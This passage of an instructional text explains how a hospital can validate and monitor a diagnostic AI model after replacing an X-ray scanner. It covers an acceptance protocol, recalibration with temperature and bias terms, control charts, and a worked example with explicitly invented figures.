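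Another check is to scan the same object repeatedly. A pathology laboratory can keep a set of 30 slides and rescan them every month and after every service visit. If the model's probabilities change by more than they usually do between two scans, something in the scanner has probably changed. Radiology departments can't repeatedly expose a patient to radiation, but they can image a *phantom*, a test object with known properties. Phantom images show changes in brightness, noise or sharpness, but they may not show an effect on the features of a particular disease.

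### An acceptance protocol

A hospital can combine these checks into a protocol and agree it before the new equipment arrives:

1. Record the scanner's make, model, serial number, firmware and main settings with every prediction, along with the version of the model, its temperature, any bias terms and the decision threshold.
2. Check that the manufacturer supports the new scanner. If the hospital wants to fit its own correction, it should ask whether the software's authorisation allows this.
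3. Run the model in the background on consecutive cases, without showing the results to doctors. Use one part of the labelled cases to fit a correction, and keep the rest as an acceptance sample.
4. Write down the limits for ranking and calibration before anyone sees the results, and test the final version once on the acceptance sample.
5. Decide in advance which results will lead to recalibration, retraining or withdrawal, and who has the authority to switch the model off.
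6. Keep the previous model, correction and threshold so that staff can restore them or compare their outputs with those of the new version.

If the model fails the test in step 4, the team needs new cases for the next attempt. Going back to the old model (step 6) helps only if a software change caused the problem, because it doesn't undo a change in the scanner.

### One scanner replacement

All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital takes about 200 X-rays a week of patients with suspected pneumonia and is replacing its X-ray unit. The AUC on the old unit was 0.90. The manufacturer's authorised plan covers the new unit and allows each site to fit a temperature and a bias term. The hospital agrees these limits:

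| Check | Limit | Action if the result is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the fitting sample | At least 0.85 | Keep the model off the new unit and ask the manufacturer about retraining |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Whole 95% interval between −0.06 and 0.06 | Refit the correction and test it on new cases |
| Calibration slope | Whole 95% interval between 0.7 and 1.4 | Refit the correction and test it on new cases |
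| Control charts | $\alpha=0.0005$ per labelled case | Hide the probabilities and look for the cause |
| New firmware or settings | Any change | Hide the probabilities and repeat the acceptance test |

In the first three weeks, the hospital collects 600 consecutive X-rays from the new unit. Two radiologists label them without seeing the model's output. The hospital uses 200 of them for fitting and keeps the other 400 for acceptance testing.

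On the 200 fitting cases, the AUC is 0.89, so the model still ranks patients well. But its mean confidence is 0.91, while its accuracy is only 0.80. The 95% interval for this gap is about 0.05 to 0.17, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. The hospital fits a temperature and a bias term, then looks at the acceptance sample.

On those 400 cases, the corrected model has a mean confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.81. The interval for the gap is −0.03 to 0.05, and the slope is 0.94, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.13. Both intervals lie within the limits, so the hospital starts showing the probabilities to doctors. If the hospital had tested only 100 cases, the interval for the gap would have been about ±0.08, too wide to pass even if the model had been perfectly calibrated.

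From then on, the radiologists label 25 randomly chosen X-rays each week, and the labels take two weeks to arrive. The hospital runs two charts, one for overconfidence and one for underconfidence. At the chosen limit, each chart should raise a false alarm about once in 2,000 labelled cases, or 80 weeks, so the hospital expects a false alarm from one or the other roughly every 40 weeks. With $\alpha=0.005$, false alarms would have come every four weeks, and staff would probably have started to ignore the alarms.

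In the twentieth week, a service engineer changes the unit's default sharpening. The firmware number stays the same, so the change doesn't show up in the log. The overconfidence chart raises an alarm after 60 labelled cases from the altered unit. Collecting those cases takes 2.4 weeks and labelling them takes two more. By then, nearly 900 patients have been X-rayed with the new setting.

The hospital hides the probabilities, and the radiologists keep working without them. Staff confirm that the model, temperature and bias term match the archived copies, so the software has not changed. They find the new sharpening setting in the service record. The engineer restores the old setting, and the hospital repeats the acceptance test on 400 new X-rays before it shows the probabilities again. If the new setting had been necessary, the hospital would have had to fit another correction to images taken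 with it.

The hospital then looks for ways to shorten the delay. Labelling 50 X-rays a week instead of 25 would have cut it by 1.2 weeks, while labelling the same 25 within three days would have cut it by about 1.6 weeks without any extra reading. A weekly phantom image might have shown the new sharpening within days, so the hospital adds one to the protocol.
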